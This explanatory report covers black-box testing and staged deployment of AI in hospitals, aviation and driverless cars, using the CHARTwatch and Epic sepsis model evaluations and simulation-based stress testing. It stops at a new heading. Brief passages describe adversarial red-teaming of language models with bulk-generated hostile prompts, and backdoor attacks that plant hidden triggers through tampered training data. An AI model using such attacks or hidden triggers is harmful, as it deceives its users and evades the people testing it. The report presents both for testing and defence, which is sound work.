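# Black-Box Testing and Staged Deployment of AI in High-Stakes Settings

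## Black-box tests, staged deployment and why high stakes call for both

Black-box testing judges a system by its outputs alone. A tester chooses inputs and decides whether the outputs are acceptable, without seeing the code or the calculations that produce them. Staged deployment brings a system into real use in limited steps, with a decision before each one. This contains the harm from any fault the tests missed and leaves time to correct it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the two together in hospitals, on roads and in chatbots.

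In white-box testing, testers can examine the system's code, its weights (the numbers set during training) or the intermediate values it computes for a given input, or they can retrain it. There are many levels of access between a fully closed system and a fully open one.

Black-box testing and staged deployment both come from software and safety engineering. Software teams have long released new versions to a small share of users first, which they call a canary release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on how to respond when a model's data change, describes this as standard practice. But it warns that the research behind canary releases concerns products that companies judge by user engagement or system metrics, and that there is little formal work on how the practice carries over to learned models whose inputs keep shifting. Trying a bad version on 1% of users loses a web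 shop some sales, but in a hospital it may kill a patient. To prevent that kind of harm, safety engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, design safeguards, and test whether the safeguards work.

An AI function is a task within a larger system that a learned model performs, such as detecting pedestrians or estimating which patients are getting worse. The rest of the system (sensors, databases, brakes, nurses) matters too, since a correct output is useless if it arrives late or reaches the wrong person. A setting is high-stakes when an error can cause severe, irreversible or widely shared harm. On a hospital ward, a model that misses a patient's decline can delay treatment until it no longer works. In a driverless car, a failure to detect a pedestrian can kill within seconds. A language model that gives wrong advice about a drug's dose may do modest harm in any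 one conversation, but the error repeats because everyone who asks a similar question is using the same model.

Engineers rely more on testing for an AI function than for ordinary software, for reasons given in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). They can write down what a conventional component should do and check the code against it. For a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples, and nobody knows how to state formally, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. Engineers can prove some narrow properties mathematically, but the methods do not scale to large neural networks.

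### A hospital model and four terms

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that serves a 78-bed general medicine ward with about 4,000 admissions a year. Every hour a script collects each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs, and a statistical model classifies the patient's risk of dying in hospital or being transferred to intensive care as high, medium or low. When a patient enters the high-risk group, the system sends a message to the doctors' and the charge nurse's phones.

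A demand is one occasion on which the system must act. For CHARTwatch it could be one hourly score, one hospital stay, or one deteriorating patient, and the choice changes every figure that follows. The ward held about 84 patients a day, so hourly scoring produces roughly 2,000 scores a day, compared with a mean of 2.6 alerts a day. Almost any error rate looks tiny when calculated per score. *P-WIN deployment*, a paper on a similar tool for children in intensive care, notes that earlier evaluations counted by patient or by admission, although clinicians have to deal with individual alerts.

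The failure probability per demand is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from its real use. Suppose a demand is a patient who later dies in hospital or enters intensive care, and the system fails if this patient never reaches the high-risk group. In the first 19 months of real use, 56.5% of such patients reached that group, which gives a failure probability of about 44%. Another 41.9% reached medium risk but no higher. If those also count as successes, the failure probability drops below 2%, but a medium rating appears only on staff lists and in e-mails and triggers no phone message.

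The choice of denominator can change the result just as much. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a live test of a different model on 2,625 patients, with 86 deteriorations among them. The model's red alert caught 14% of these events and missed about 74, which is 86 misses per hundred deteriorations, or fewer than three per hundred patients admitted. Neither failure probability means much until someone has specified which failures matter. The developers had accepted many misses to reduce false alarms. Of the red alerts, 60% were right, compared with 16% of alerts from a standard bedside score at a threshold that caught 38% of the events.

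"Drawn from its real use" refers to the operational profile, which is the inputs and conditions that occur in practice and how often each occurs. A ward's profile includes how old and how ill its patients are, which diseases they are admitted for and how often nurses record a blood pressure. Test data can differ from this profile in ways that are easy to overlook. The Toronto team left very short and very long stays out of the data used to build the model, because outliers might have distorted it, but kept them in the final test data because a working ward has such stays.

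A test oracle is the rule, person or reference that decides whether an output is correct. For CHARTwatch, the oracle was what later happened to the patient, but the score depended on which outcomes the team counted. On the same test data, 17% of alerts were right if only death and intensive care counted, and 31% if transfers to palliative care and to a unit for sicker patients counted too. Once staff respond to alerts, a success can also look like a false alarm, because the record of a flagged patient saved by treatment shows an alert with no bad outcome after it. Pou-Prom and colleagues raise this as an obstacle to retraining the model, but it also distorts the scoring. Many AI functions have no such outcome to wait for. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a review of how software development changes when models learn from data, notes that for most inputs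 to a learned component nobody knows the expected output.

### From stored records to full use

Different fields have settled on much the same order of steps, under different names. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, moves from offline evaluation to simulator stress tests, a passive "shadow mode", a limited canary release and then full deployment. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an offline check, shadow traffic, a canary and full promotion for changes to a model or the systems that run it. In medicine, *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends a silent phase, a pilot of the workflow and then a study of the effect on patients.

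**Offline tests** run the system on stored inputs with known correct answers. They are cheap, repeatable and physically safe, although using stored medical records still carries a privacy risk. The CHARTwatch team used admissions from April 2011 to December 2019 and split them by date, so that they tested the model on later patients than those it was trained on. This offline work was enough to expose errors in the data, including a recorded body temperature of 6,932 °C. But stored records cannot show whether the same data will arrive in time on a live ward, or what doctors will do with a prediction. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* makes this point even about external validation, which tests a model on data from outside the setting where it was built.

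Stored inputs also stay the same whatever the system does. If the software brakes late, the pedestrian in the recording still keeps walking. In a **simulation**, each output changes what happens next, and engineers can stage thousands of collisions without hurting anyone. The drawback, according to *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), is model error, meaning that the simulated world is wrong in places. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a robot arm that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact with a real object, because the simulator had idealised how much the gripper gives and used a perfectly regular clock. In a software-only simulation, the main danger is misplaced confidence. Once engineers connect real devices to the simulator, they can learn how fast the hardware responds, but they can also break something.

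For language models, the simulated part may be small. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with a model already in use, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. The method's strength is its realistic inputs, but the user never replies to the candidate. The simulation may therefore miss how people and the new model adapt to each other over several turns, and it may not fully reproduce the state of any software tools the model was using.

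**Shadow operation** runs the system on live inputs while its developers record the outputs and nobody acts on them. In medicine this is usually called a silent trial. CHARTwatch began one in November 2019, just as the hospital was changing its test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. The new test reported values on a different scale, so the team had to convert them. Connections to some databases also proved unreliable, and the team dropped medications and nurses' notes from the model's inputs, with no loss of performance. More work on the old records would not have exposed either problem. For language models, according to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, copied live traffic should similarly exercise real prompt lengths and batch sizes that a fixed offline set does not.

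The alerts were also less accurate on live data. The team had used historical data to set the alert threshold so that 40% of flagged patients would go on to one of the four outcomes (death, intensive care, the unit for sicker patients, or palliative care). In the silent period, 31% did, as noted above. The reason for the drop is hard to identify because the pandemic had arrived, the troponin test had changed, and the new data included the very short and very long stays.

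Because nobody acts on the outputs, this step poses little direct danger, but it makes further use of live personal data and takes time. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* ties the length of a silent trial to how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts. The Toronto trial was planned to last four months, but the pandemic extended it by six.

**Limited use** is the first step in which an error can hurt someone, and the first that can show how people respond. CHARTwatch went live in August 2020 for 2 of the ward's 7 medical teams, then reached the other teams, the nurses and the palliative care service over six weeks. Under the hospital's protocol, nurses should measure a flagged patient's vital signs every four hours. They did so after about 65% of alerts in the first months and about 74% by the winter of 2021–22. A silent trial cannot measure this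 follow-up, and an alert cannot protect a patient without it. Errors can also cause harm in less obvious ways than missing a patient. The charge nurses used the risk groups to assign more experienced nurses to high-risk patients, so a wrong rating could take skilled care away from someone else.

**Wider use** exposes the system to rare cases and slow changes, and provides enough patients to measure an effect. The team began to silence alerts after a patient's fifth only in March 2022, about seventeen months after the full launch, because staff had reported that a few patients were triggering a great many. The effect on deaths took even longer to establish. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), a statement from the network that runs the hospital, reports a 26% lower risk of unanticipated death. According to *Machine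 Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such studies, the underlying research compared 13,649 general medicine admissions from before and after the launch, and also looked at 8,470 admissions to other medical units that had no alerts. This is decent evidence, and far better than a good score on old records, but the study was not a randomised trial and a pandemic fell between the two periods, so some of the difference may have other causes. At this stage, any fault in the system also reaches every patient on the ward.

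A later step does not make the earlier ones redundant. Singh and colleagues give the example of a software timing fault that left no trace in the logs. Engineers cannot recover such a fault from a field trial, but they can rerun a simulation as often as they like.

### What tests before use leave open

The National Academies report gives reasons to doubt that enough offline testing and simulation could make exposure unnecessary. One is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a system and those it receives in use. Learning methods tend to achieve a low average error by doing worse on rare cases, so if the rare cases become common, errors rise. The report's example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in one that treats mostly military veterans or people from rural areas.

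The other reason is that roads and hospitals are open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or disease turn up even under the conditions for which engineers designed the system. During CHARTwatch's silent trial, Covid-19 patients filled the ward, other patients moved elsewhere in the hospital and new care teams formed, none of which appeared in eight years of records. Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs and test it on unfamiliar examples that they have held back. That test is sound only if those examples resemble the surprises that come after deployment, and the report concludes that nobody can check this beforehand. Practitioners seem to agree. Alenezi says they release in stages for the reason given in the title of an interview study by Shankar and colleagues, "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

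So tests before use are safe but incomplete, and developers have to get the missing evidence from real use. That puts people at risk, including some who never agreed to take part, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car. Deploying in small steps reduces the risk but also limits the evidence. A trial with two medical teams over a few weeks will include only a handful of deteriorating patients, too few to learn much about a rare failure, and a larger trial would put more patients at risk. A developer therefore has to decide, preferably in advance, how much test evidence to require before first exposing people to the system, and how much safe operation at one level of exposure justifies moving to the next.

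## Designing and scoring a black-box test

Before anyone can decide how much test evidence is enough, someone has to write down what the system must do. The tester then chooses inputs, runs the system on them, judges the outputs and reports the result with its uncertainty. Choices at each step can greatly change the result. The Epic Sepsis Model illustrates this because several research groups have tested it in different ways. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software in many US hospitals, supplies the model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes.

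### Fixing the requirement

The claim "detects sepsis early" is too vague to test. A testable version specifies the patients (for example, adults on general wards), the score that triggers an alert, the share of septic patients the model must catch and how long before onset, the number of false alarms staff will tolerate, and the definition of sepsis. The tester should set all of this before seeing any results, since afterwards it is easy to pick the threshold that looks best.

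The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives test teams a role in writing requirements. Requirements must be testable in practice as well as in principle, which means a team must be able to build a workable test programme that would produce the evidence. The guidebook treats comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output, making it hard to generalise from particular tests. The first edition leaves most of the problems of generative AI to later editions.

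The requirement must also identify what is being tested. *Evaluate*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, reserves the term "formal testing" for the phase when the system's version is fixed and the results determine whether it goes into production. Changing a model's parameters can alter its behaviour widely, whereas a small change to ordinary software may have limited effects, so more of the old tests need to be rerun for each new version of a model. A system that keeps learning in use can change without a new version number, and its test results then go out of date unnoticed.

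### Choosing inputs

Testers often begin with equivalence partitioning, a technique in the international software testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4. They divide the possible inputs into classes that the system should handle alike, then test some members of each. For a sepsis model, the classes might be emergency and surgical patients, or patients with and without cancer. The method is good at exposing groups that the developer neglected. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of Epic's separate model for children at eight New York facilities, where it caught 36% of sepsis cases overall but only 22% among Black children. In ordinary software, one example can often represent its class because every member runs through the same code. A learned model may treat members of the same class differently, so each class needs many examples. The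 method will still miss failures in groups that nobody thought to define.

Boundary-value testing uses inputs on either side of a limit, where programmers often confuse "more than" with "at least". In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) describe one such limit in the second version of Epic's model. On Epic's advice, they disregarded scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count was available. A tester could test this rule with patients at 59, 60 and 61 minutes, with and without the count. Such tests find more mistakes in the code around the model than in the model itself, whose own boundaries rarely match those in the specification.

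Some failures occur only when two or more conditions are present at once. A pedestrian detector may work in darkness or rain alone but fail when it is both dark and raining. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can include every pairing of values at least once. This method, called pairwise testing, can miss failures that need three conditions. One image per pairing is also weak evidence about a learned model, so testers would repeat the set with different images.

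These methods choose inputs for their variety, so they cannot give the failure probability per demand. To estimate that probability, the tester samples from the operational profile, for example by taking every admission over several months. Such a sample finds frequent failures but easily misses rare cases. If one patient in a thousand has some unusual condition, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no one with it. The tester can take extra cases from a small group, then weight each group's failure rate by its share of real use. Suppose a model fails on 5 of 500 adults and 50 of 500 children, and children make up 5% of real patients. The raw failure rate is 5.5%, but the weighted rate is 1.45% (95% of 1%, plus 5% of 10%). Whatever the sampling method, the model must not have seen the test cases in training, or the test will partly measure memorization.

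In adversarial probing, a red team of people deliberately tries to make the system fail. They can find failures that random sampling almost never would. Language models can also write hostile prompts in bulk and adapt the ones that nearly succeed, and engineers can automate the search for failures in vehicles and robots using simulation. If 40 of 200 hostile prompts succeed, the result shows that the failure exists and gives some idea of how hard it was to find, but it doesn't mean the system will fail 20% of the time in ordinary use. If a red team finds no failures, it may have lacked time or skill.

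Even a good red team cannot find some kinds of failure. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a secret trigger appears. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which concerns the US Air Force, calls testing against all possible triggers intractable. It recommends making such attacks hard to carry out and monitoring the system for degraded performance while it runs.

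### Running the system more than once

Many language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer at one moment and a bad one the next. Suppose one prompt produces a dangerous answer 2% of the time. A single run misses the failure 98% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is 0.98ⁿ, so ten runs still miss it 82% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

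0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

which means 149 runs. If 10,000 people send the same prompt, about 200 of them will get the dangerous answer.

A tester learns more about the system's average failure rate by running 149 different prompts once each than by running one prompt 149 times. Repeating one prompt shows whether that prompt is reasonably safe, which is worth doing for a question about a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. Developers can often reduce the randomness of the system's output, which makes test results more consistent, but those results do not apply to a product that runs at a different setting.

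A test report also has to state how it scores repeated attempts at the same question. A system that is right half the time will be right at least once in five tries 97% of the time. Counting any correct answer as a pass will therefore make the system look excellent, even though a patient who asks once has a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer.

### Deciding whether an output is right

A test oracle is a means of deciding whether a system's output is correct. For a learned model, the oracle may be missing, expensive or disputed, because nobody can write down the rule the model should follow. Testers call this the oracle problem.

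The oracle for sepsis, meaning the standard that determines which patients had it, is disputed. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and scored the same predictions against three established definitions.

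| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen septic patient above a randomly chosen patient without sepsis; random guessing gives 0.5. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is roughly the share of flagged visits that involved sepsis, averaged over possible alert thresholds. The model's AUROC is highest on SEP-1, while its AUPRC is highest on Sepsis-3, the definition used to train it. The choice of oracle alone more than doubled the number of patients counted as septic.

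Metamorphic testing checks the relation between two outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either. The tester takes a case, changes it in a way that should have a predictable effect, runs both versions and compares the outputs. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as a patient's bed number, should not change the diagnosis. In other tests, the tester predicts the direction of the change. For example, a larger overdose of the same drug should not produce a milder warning. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, an international guideline on testing AI-based systems, includes this method.

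A tester can change a detail that should not matter, such as a patient's bed number, and check whether the model's answer changes. This test can reveal inconsistency even on cases that no expert has labelled, but it cannot find an error that the model makes consistently. A model that called every patient healthy would pass every time. The tester can also be wrong about which details are irrelevant, since age and sex matter to many diagnoses and even a home address can point to an exposure. If the model's outputs are random, its answer may also change by chance. When a system answers "pneumonia" in 90% of runs and "bronchitis" in the rest, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time even if the changed detail has no effect, so the tester has to run each version many times and compare how often each answer appears.

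Free-text answers need a grader. People can weigh things that no fixed rule covers, but they get tired, disagree with each other and tend to give fluent, confident writing too much credit. A written marking guide helps, as does having two people grade separately and a third settle their disagreements. Language models can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but they tend to score long answers and answers in their own style too highly, and some change their verdict when the order of two answers is switched. A model grader may also make the same mistake as the model under test and pass a wrong answer. Before relying on a model grader, testers should compare its verdicts with careful human ones on a sample of answers.

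Small grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on 1% of 10,000 answers. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of good answers will flag 90 real failures and 198 false ones, for a measured failure rate of 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by calculating (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. But a small mistake in the estimated error rates can change the result a lot. If the tester thinks the grader wrongly fails 2.5% of good answers instead of 2%, the same formula gives about 0.4%.

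### Michigan's test of the Epic model

The best-known outside test of the first version came from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They needed only the model's scores and the patients' records. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the public health surveillance criteria, or if it had a billing code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6. The published figures give this breakdown:

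| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 septic stays, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 septic stays it flagged. Its AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

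Such an interval accounts for chance in which patients turned up. For the sensitivity, it runs from about 31% to 35%. The New York test of the children's model covered 166,943 visits, but only 189 involved sepsis, so the interval around its 36% sensitivity is much wider, from about 29% to 43%. Neither interval accounts for a doubtful definition of sepsis or for differences between hospitals. According to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a statement from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), the first version of Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

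Much of the gap between Michigan's figure and Epic's came from the oracle. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, explained in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

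A later study at the same hospital shows how much the timing of predictions affects the score. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the first version on 77,582 stays. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had ordered tests or treatment suggesting that they suspected sepsis. Only the last figure describes cases in which an alert could have given the staff new information.

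Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's objections to the 2021 study. The company argued that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It considered the threshold too low for ward doctors and nurses, though suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients. It also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs.

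The argument about the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic suggested, and a higher one would reduce false alarms but miss more than the 67% of cases already missed. The AUROC also doesn't depend on any one threshold. Whether the formula was available doesn't affect the result either, because Michigan judged only the scores. The point about tuning is stronger, because a model fitted to local patients might have done better. Epic (2021) also cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Both findings can be true, because a system that misses most cases may still speed up treatment for some of the patients it detects.

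### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, including Michigan's, while the old one ran silently. The new model did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new model was already triggering alerts, which may have influenced what doctors ordered and so which patients met the definition of sepsis. But sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so this probably does not explain the improvement.

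False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to reach that 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The 60% also excludes patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 30% of septic cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. Some of the excluded patients probably arrived already septic, too late for any prediction, but a hospital still needs to account for them when planning its staffing.

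TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. The review put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the second version, but by Epic's own count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025, when 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

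## Searching simulations for dangerous failures

The Michigan researchers could count the Epic model's failures because sepsis is fairly common in hospitals. Car crashes are much rarer. US drivers crash about once every 500,000 miles, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). A team that simulates ordinary driving therefore spends nearly all its computing time on trips without a crash. A search algorithm can instead look for the conditions in which the system fails.

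The system under test, such as a car's driving software, runs inside a simulator and acts as it would on the road. At each time step, the search algorithm introduces a disturbance, which is a change to something the system doesn't control, such as the error in a sensor reading, the wind or another driver's next move. The search is a form of black-box testing because the algorithm needs to know only how each run turned out, including how close the vehicles came if they didn't collide. It uses this to choose the disturbances for later runs.

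### Three tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. In their notation, *x* is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, *p*(*x*) is how probable that sequence is in real use, and *f*(*x*) is what happens in the run. The safety property, ψ, might be that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A run that breaks this rule, written *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ, contains a near mid-air collision.

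Falsification means finding any failure at all:

find *x* such that *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ.

A single failure disproves the claim that the system is always safe, but that failure may be too improbable to matter. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road too late for any driving software to avoid a collision.

Most-likely-failure search looks for the failure with the highest probability:

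maximise *p*(*x*) subject to *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ.

This gives engineers a failure that is more likely to be worth fixing. It doesn't measure how often the system fails, because thousands of less likely failures can have a higher combined probability than the most likely one.

Failure probability estimation counts all the failures, each in proportion to its real probability:

*P*(fail) = E[1{*f*(*x*) ∉ ψ}], with *x* drawn from *p*(*x*).

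The term in braces is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over runs. If *p*(*x*) matches the operational profile, the result is the failure probability per demand, where each run counts as one demand.

Falsification needs only a simulator and a list of possible disturbances. To find the most likely failure, the tester must also know which of two failures is more probable. To estimate the probability of failure, the tester needs accurate probabilities for the disturbances, because any error in them carries over to the estimate.

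### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a way to search for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. The search goes as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft on converging courses.
2. At each time step, the algorithm picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. A less likely disturbance earns less.
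3. If the run ends in a failure, the algorithm receives a fixed bonus. If it ends safely, the algorithm pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.
4. The algorithm updates its estimates of which disturbances pay off, and the simulator starts again.

The logarithms steer the algorithm toward likely sequences. Suppose a collision can result from either three mild disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, or one violent disturbance with a probability of 0.0001. The mild sequence has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001, so it is ten times as likely. Its logarithms add up to −6.9, compared with −9.2 for the violent disturbance, so it earns a higher reward. The miss distance guides the search before the algorithm has found any failure, because a run in which the aircraft pass 600 feet apart earns a higher reward than one in which they pass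 2,000 feet apart.

Lee and colleagues tested software that hid its internal state, so the algorithm could not save a run halfway through and return to it. Instead, they had it choose random seeds, the numbers from which a simulator generates its chance events. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the algorithm can replay the start of a promising run and try a different continuation. It mostly explores continuations that have scored well, but also some that it has rarely tried.

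### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They took 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data and searched each with 2,000 simulations. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per encounter, it found them in 25 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison on a laptop, random simulation was given the same computing time as the search and found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

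These percentages are not collision risks, because the encounters were already likely to bring aircraft close together and the algorithm then steered the pilots' manoeuvres towards dangerous outcomes. The search was valuable for the examples it found. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond. One pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, which brought the two together. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and kept closing without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it, but the search found it without any hint about where to look.

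The team also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was to replace, and rewarded runs in which only one of them failed. For each system, they searched 2,700 encounters for failures that the other avoided, and found 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. This suggests that ACAS X is safer but doesn't show by how much. For the size of the difference, Lee and colleagues cite a random simulation of about 75 million encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS.

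### Importance sampling

Few teams can run 75 million simulations for every new version, and many failures occur less than once in that many runs. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then weights the results to correct for this. Testers make the same correction when they include extra cases from a small group of patients.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on 0.1% of real trips. The driving software crashes on 2% of those trips and never on the others, so the true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000. If the tester simulates 1,000 ordinary trips, about one will include a sharp cut-in and almost certainly none will crash. Now the tester makes cut-ins happen on half the trips. About 500 of the 1,000 trips include one, and about 10 of those crash. The raw crash rate is 1%, which is 500 times too high. The tester corrects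 it by giving each crash a weight equal to the true probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation, or 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then

(10 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.00002,

which is the right answer. Ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 trips to produce 10 crashes. In general, if the tester draws *N* runs from a sampling distribution *q*(*x*) instead of *p*(*x*), the estimate is

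*P*(fail) ≈ (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the runs that failed.

The same example shows how the method can go wrong. A trip without a cut-in has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. If just one of those trips had ended in a crash, it would have added 0.002 to the estimate, a hundred times as much as the other ten crashes combined. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign of a poorly chosen sampling distribution. A tester who simulated only trips with cut-ins would never have seen that crash, and the estimate would have looked precise while being far too low, so *q*(*x*) must be above zero wherever a failure is possible. Testers who simulate only unusual conditions may miss most crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of crashes involving driverless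 cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

The best possible sampling distribution would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real probability, but the tester would need to know the failure probability already to construct it. A related method, subset simulation, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one run in ten brings two cars within 10 metres, one in ten of those brings them within 3 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the failure probability is 1 in 1,000, and the tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests in industry, practitioners say they already use similar techniques but struggle when a scenario has many variables.

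### Hostile traffic

Feng and colleagues used importance sampling to test driving software against simulated traffic built from records of real driving. The surrounding cars usually behave as human drivers do, but at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous move, such as a sudden cut-in. The team trained a neural network to set the probability of that move. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful (99.78% of time steps in the basic experiment), so they removed these moments from the training data.

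In that experiment, each test covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway. The software crashed in 0.32% of tests in hostile traffic and in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the experiment. To estimate the rate to within 30% either way, Feng and colleagues needed 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but an average of 91,000 in hostile traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips on a three-lane highway, the reduction was about 940-fold.

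They also put a real car on two test tracks, with virtual cars around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

In this study, "unbiased" means that the weighted result agrees on average with ordinary *simulated* traffic. Whether it also agrees with real traffic depends on the traffic model, which included road layouts and moving vehicles but left out weather and temporary changes to the road. In one version of the training, the network learned from the traffic it was generating. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. The team could see this because they also had results from 234 million ordinary tests. A developer who adopts the method to avoid running those tests would not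 have that comparison and could easily miss the error.

Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, now propose this kind of test as half of an independent assessment of driverless cars before large-scale use. The other half resembles a driving exam, with fixed scenarios that range from routine to dangerous.

### A commercial truck

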